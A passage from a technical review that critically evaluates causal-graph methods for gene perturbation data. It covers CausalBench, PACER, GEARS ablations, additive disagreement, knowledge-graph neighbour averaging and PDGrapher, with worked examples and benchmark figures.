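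Chevalley and colleagues suggest that two common assumptions hold causal algorithms back: that the graph has no loops, and that the data include every common cause. Gene regulation is full of feedback loops, and no experiment measures every gene. They may well be right, but Mean Difference's lead is weak evidence for this explanation, because a list of measured effects would do well on this benchmark whether or not gene regulation had loops.

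### Edges that databases list

Researchers often test a GNN that predicts gene interactions by hiding some of the edges in a curated database and scoring how well it recovers them. This score measures how well the predictions agree with the database, not how well they match what happens when someone perturbs a gene.

Chevalley and colleagues checked how many database links passed the perturbation test, meaning that switching one gene significantly changed the activity of the other:

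| Database | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on where proteins bind DNA (ChIP-seq) | 16% | 13% |
| STRING, all protein links | 25% | 17% |
| STRING, physical contacts only | 30% | 17% |
| CORUM, curated protein complexes | 39% | 20% |

Random pairs are the natural comparison. The graph from GES left out almost all gene pairs, so its false omission rate should be close to the share of random pairs that pass, about 18.5% in K562 and 13.6% in RPE1. By this estimate, the ChIP-seq links were no more likely to pass than random pairs, and the CORUM links in K562 were about twice as likely. The comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different numbers of cells.

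A link that fails the perturbation test may still be real. Two proteins can bind each other without either affecting how much RNA the cell makes from the other's gene, and Perturb-seq measures RNA. Such a link correctly describes binding, but a biologist who reads it as "switch off A and B will respond" will usually be wrong.

Databases can also favour models that learn correlations. STRING draws some of its links from co-expression and text mining, and well-studied genes have more entries. CATRAN, the challenge entry closest to a GNN, replaces each gene's representation with a weighted sum of all the others, which amounts to message passing on a fully connected graph with learned edge weights. It did comparatively well against the databases on K562 cells but barely improved when given more perturbations. Chevalley and colleagues suspect that its representations mainly encode co-expression,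 which databases often reflect. A GNN that recovers held-out database edges could also be encoding mainly co-expression.

### PACER

Several causal algorithms search over all graphs and add a penalty for loops, which becomes slow and unstable with many genes. PACER, by Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues (2026), considers only graphs without loops. Any such graph amounts to an ordering of the genes and a choice of which earlier genes affect which later ones. PACER therefore learns a number θ for each gene, where a higher number makes an earlier position likelier, and a number p for each possible edge. The probability that the graph contains the edge i→j is

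pᵢⱼ × e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

If θ is 2 for gene Z and 0 for gene X, Z comes before X with probability 0.88. With p = 0.9, the edge Z→X then has probability 0.79.

Training draws graphs from these probabilities and scores each graph by how well it predicts each gene's activity from its parents' activity, minus a penalty for the number of edges. It then raises the probability of graphs with higher scores. In cells where an experimenter perturbed a gene, the score leaves out that gene's term, which has the same effect as removing the edges into it. If all effects are linear and the noise is Gaussian, an exact formula replaces the random draws.

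Suppose PACER's data include control cells and cells with B switched off. In world 2, the graph B→C fits both groups because C agrees with B in 82% of cells in each. The graph C→B fits badly because it implies that C stays on in half of the cells with B switched off, when only 18% have it on. PACER should choose B→C, which is correct.

In world 1 with Z unmeasured, C stays on in half of the cells, so B→C fits badly. The graph C→B fits perfectly because it accounts for the correlation in the control cells, and the score leaves out B in the cells where someone switched it. PACER should therefore return C→B, although an experiment that switched C would show no effect on B. Viñas Torné and colleagues rule this case out by explicitly assuming that no hidden variable affects two measured ones.

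On CausalBench, the best version of PACER had a Wasserstein distance of 0.213 on RPE1, compared with 0.194 for the next-best method, DCDI-G. On K562 it scored 0.183, level with DCDI-G and just below SDCD (0.186). PACER took under a minute on K562, while DCDI-G took almost six hours. PACER's false omission rates were poor, at 0.148 and 0.190, compared with 0.110 and 0.172 for a simple method that orders genes by variance and then runs regressions.

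The published comparison leaves out the challenge entries, including Mean Difference, which scored 0.712 on RPE1. That score doesn't make PACER's graph worse, because Mean Difference lists every strong effect, direct or indirect, whereas PACER is designed to keep only the direct ones. The benchmark doesn't measure whether effects are direct, so it also can't confirm that PACER's edges are.

A second experiment is more informative because it tests the intervention claim. On a data set with close to a thousand genes and 248 perturbations, Viñas Torné and colleagues held out whole interventions, which a list of measured effects could not predict, and measured how well the fitted graphs predicted them. PACER beat the three methods they compared it with in all three experimental conditions.

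### Edges from neural networks' predictions

Accurate predictions from a network could substitute for the missing perturbation experiments. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that adding predicted perturbations to the real ones before running the best challenge methods lowered the false omission rate. That rate can also fall because a method returns more edges. On K562, Mean Difference's rate fell from 0.169 to 0.134 when it returned 5,000 edges instead of 1,000, while its average effect shrank.

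In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang passed the predictions of four neural models to four causal discovery algorithms and compared the resulting graphs with edges from real experiments. The graphs based on GEARS, CPA and the foundation model Geneformer were not significantly better than a sparse linear regression fitted to control cells alone. STATE, a foundation model from 2025, did clearly better, with an F1 of 0.462.

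Alwani and Wang take the F1 of 0.46 to mean that more than half of the real edges are missing, which doesn't quite follow. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted edges that are real) with recall (the share of real edges found), and a precision of 0.35 with a recall of 0.68 also gives 0.46. Their more useful diagnosis is that the models predict similar, widespread responses to every perturbation, so too many genes seem to respond. Correcting the sizes of the predicted effects closed only about 40% of the gap, and the rest came from how the genes vary together.

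Edges taken from inside a trained model have done little better. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) derived links between genes from the internal computations of such models, which are not GNNs, and checked 282,250 gene pairs against perturbation data from K562 cells. The predicted direction of the effect was right in 56.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and the predicted and measured sizes had a rank correlation of 0.038. For 36 of the 599 source genes, the predicted targets included significantly more responsive genes than expected, but about 30 would pass that threshold by chance.

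### Removing GEARS's graphs

GEARS doesn't infer a graph, so CausalBench can't score it directly. But researchers can train it without its graphs and see whether it predicts interventions worse. Gao (2026) did this in *Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?*, using pairs of genes from the Norman data. In each of three random splits, Gao held out 25 pairs whose genes appeared in training singly but not together, for a total of 75 evaluations.

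The comparison is with the additive baseline, which sums the two measured single-gene effects. The error is the average absolute difference between predicted and observed changes over about 5,000 genes.

| Version | Error | Evaluations won against the additive baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GEARS with both graphs | 0.0336 | 0 of 75 |
| Without the Gene Ontology graph | 0.0342 | 0 of 75 |
| Without the co-expression graph | 0.0228 | 3 of 75 |
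| Without either graph | 0.0259 | 3 of 75 |
| Both graphs, no gene pairs in training | 0.0291 | 1 of 75 |
| Additive baseline | 0.0142 | – |

Removing the co-expression graph cut the error by about a third. The Gene Ontology graph reduced the error slightly when the co-expression graph was present, and more when it was absent (from 0.0259 to 0.0228). Gao also found that genes with more co-expression neighbours tended to have larger errors (a correlation of 0.63), and attributes this to messages accumulating at highly connected genes.

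GEARS's design suggests how this happens. The model passes messages over the co-expression graph before it adds the perturbation, so the messages don't carry the perturbation's effect. They give co-expressed genes similar representations, which makes the model more likely to predict similar responses, even for genes like X and Y that correlate only through Z.

The experiment doesn't show whether the damage comes from what the co-expression edges represent, because it has no control with the same number of random edges. If random edges did as much damage, the problem would be message passing over a dense graph. The graphs also don't explain all of the error, since GEARS without them still had almost twice the error of the additive baseline.

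### Additive disagreement

Gao proposes a warning sign for unreliable predictions, called additive disagreement. For a pair of genes A and B it is

AD = average over genes of | predicted change − (δ_A + δ_B) |

where δ_A and δ_B are the measured changes after switching A and B separately. If the two single effects on some gene add up to 1.5 and the model predicts 1.9, that gene contributes 0.4. A researcher can calculate it before doing the experiment on the pair.

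Across the 75 evaluations, AD had a rank correlation of 0.982 with GEARS's error. That is impressive until one works out how the two are related. Call the additive baseline's own error on a pair E. On each gene there are three values: the model's prediction, the sum and the observation. The distance from prediction to observation can't differ from the distance between prediction and sum by more than the distance between sum and observation. Averaging over genes gives

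| AD − E | ≤ model's error ≤ AD + E

If the additive baseline is exactly right, E is zero and AD equals the model's error. If the baseline is only fairly accurate, AD still limits the model's error to a narrow range. For the genes CEBPE and CEBPA, E was 0.036 and AD was 0.087, so GEARS's error had to lie between 0.051 and 0.123, and it was 0.096.

A close match is therefore expected for any model that strays far from a good baseline. GEARS's average AD was 0.0344, more than twice the baseline's average error. Ridge regression, a linear method, stayed closer to the baseline. Its average AD was 0.0113, less than the baseline's error, and its correlation was only 0.528. Gao gives the same inequality and calls AD a risk signal, which seems fair. GEARS's correlation of 0.982 mostly reflects the fact that adding the single effects works better than GEARS.

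Filtering GEARS's predictions by AD also has limited practical use. Discarding the half with the highest AD lowered the average error from 0.0336 to 0.0207, but the additive baseline beat GEARS in all 75 evaluations. A researcher who had the measurements needed to compute AD would therefore do better to use that baseline.

Gao calls the difference between the prediction and the sum the interaction that the model implies. This needs a qualification, because the model may also be wrong about the single effects. Writing f for the model's predicted changes,

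f(A, B) − (δ_A + δ_B) = [ f(A, B) − f(A) − f(B) ] + [ f(A) − δ_A ] + [ f(B) − δ_B ]

Only the first bracket is an interaction. GEARS had an error of 0.0291 even when its training data contained no pairs, which suggests that much of AD comes from elsewhere.

When error was measured on only the 20 genes that respond most to each pair, GEARS beat the additive baseline in 25.3% of the evaluations instead of none, although its average error was still higher (0.289 against 0.212). AD also became much worse at identifying GEARS's worst predictions, with its ROC AUC falling from 0.990 to 0.619.

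Most of AD comes from genes outside the top 20. GEARS differed from the sum by an average of 0.324 for the top 20 genes and 0.033 for the rest, but because AD averages over about 5,000 genes, the top 20 contribute only about 4% of the total. GEARS therefore loses every evaluation on the full set partly because of small errors on thousands of genes that hardly respond, and those errors may not matter to someone looking for the strongest responses.

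The additive baseline is accurate only relative to other models. Gao estimates that the part of the response it misses equals 68% of the total effect in the Norman data. In a second data set of 44 pairs, the missed part averages 104%, so predicting no change might do about as well. Some of this is measurement noise, but a model that could predict interactions would still have plenty of room to improve on the baseline.

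### Averaging a gene's neighbours

Curated graphs have done better on a different task, predicting the effect of a gene that nobody has switched. Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs*, tested a predictor with no training at all. It looks up the gene's neighbours in a knowledge graph, keeps those that experimenters have already switched, and averages their measured effects:

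predicted activity after switching g = control activity + (1/n) Σ δₕ

where the sum runs over the n neighbours h of gene g that appear in the training data. If switching three neighbours changed some gene by −1.0, −0.8 and −0.6, the prediction for g is −0.8. The graph combines STRING, Gene Ontology and two graphs derived from perturbation screens, with at most 20 neighbours per gene in each.

On four cell lines, this average's predictions correlated better with the observed changes than those of GEARS and scLAMBDA, another neural network, and almost as well as those of TxPert, the best model in the comparison. TxPert is itself a GNN that uses knowledge graphs, so the result does not count against GNNs in general. Fawkes and colleagues then trained a language model to add and remove neighbours, rewarding it for predictive accuracy, and the edited neighbourhoods performed as well as TxPert.

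They also estimated how well any model could do, by using half of the cells with a given perturbation to predict the other half and correcting for the smaller sample. For 60% of genes, the neighbour average was already close to this limit. Two thirds of the remaining gap came from the next 30% of genes and one third from the worst 10%. The poorly predicted genes mostly had weak effects, so there was little difference between perturbed and control cells to predict.

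Fawkes and colleagues explain the success with a simple causal model. Genes make proteins, proteins form complexes, and complexes form pathways, and a part at any level works only if all the parts below it work. If two genes' proteins belong to the same complex, switching off either gene should have the same effect, because it breaks the complex. They compare this to a car, where the failures of two suspension parts have more similar effects than the failures of a suspension part and an engine part.

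In this model, an edge between two genes means that perturbing either has a similar effect on the rest of the cell, not that one gene affects the other. This may be why database links that mostly fail CausalBench's test can still predict interventions well. A CORUM link between two members of a complex is useful for the neighbour average even if perturbing one leaves the other's activity unchanged. As with GEARS's Gene Ontology graph, neighbours with opposite effects cause errors. If one of the three neighbours above inhibited the pathway, so that perturbing it changed the gene by +0.8, the average would shrink from −0.8 to about −0.3.

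This result is compatible with Gao's. Gao tested new pairs of familiar genes, whose single effects are known and can be added to give a prediction that is hard to beat. Fawkes and colleagues tested unfamiliar genes, which have no known single effects to add. The co-expression graph hurt GEARS, while the graph built from Gene Ontology helped slightly. Gene Ontology is also one of the sources for the neighbour average.

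The neighbour average also uses experimental data, since every δₕ in the formula is a measured response to an intervention. Two of the graphs come from perturbation screens, so some of the information about which genes behave alike is interventional too. Fawkes and colleagues report that versions with other combinations of graphs also did well, so the screens probably don't fully explain the average's performance.

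### PDGrapher's approximate causal graph

PDGrapher, introduced in *Combinatorial prediction of therapeutic perturbations using causally-inspired neural networks*, makes a stronger assumption about the same kind of edge. It treats a protein-interaction network or a gene regulatory network as an approximation of the causal graph. A GNN represents the structural equations, so each gene's activity depends on that of its neighbours. The model trains on pairs of diseased and treated samples. Given a diseased state and the state that a treatment should produce, it returns the set of genes to target.

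The method also assumes that no hidden variable affects two genes in the graph, which is hard to defend for living cells. The edges themselves may be a rough approximation. In CausalBench, only 25% of the protein links in STRING passed the perturbation test in K562 cells, and 17% in RPE1 cells.

Protein interactions also have no direction, so a change at X can pass backwards through Z and wrongly alter the prediction for Y, as in the three-gene example.

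The PDGrapher paper tests the model on cell lines absent from training and on deliberately damaged graphs, but neither test can establish that the edges are causal. If X and Y share a driver in every cell line, a false causal link between them will be just as useful in a new one. Damaging the graph tests only whether the model relies on its edges, and even a large loss of accuracy wouldn't prove them causal. The neighbour average, for example, depends entirely on its edges and works well when they mean only that two genes have similar effects.
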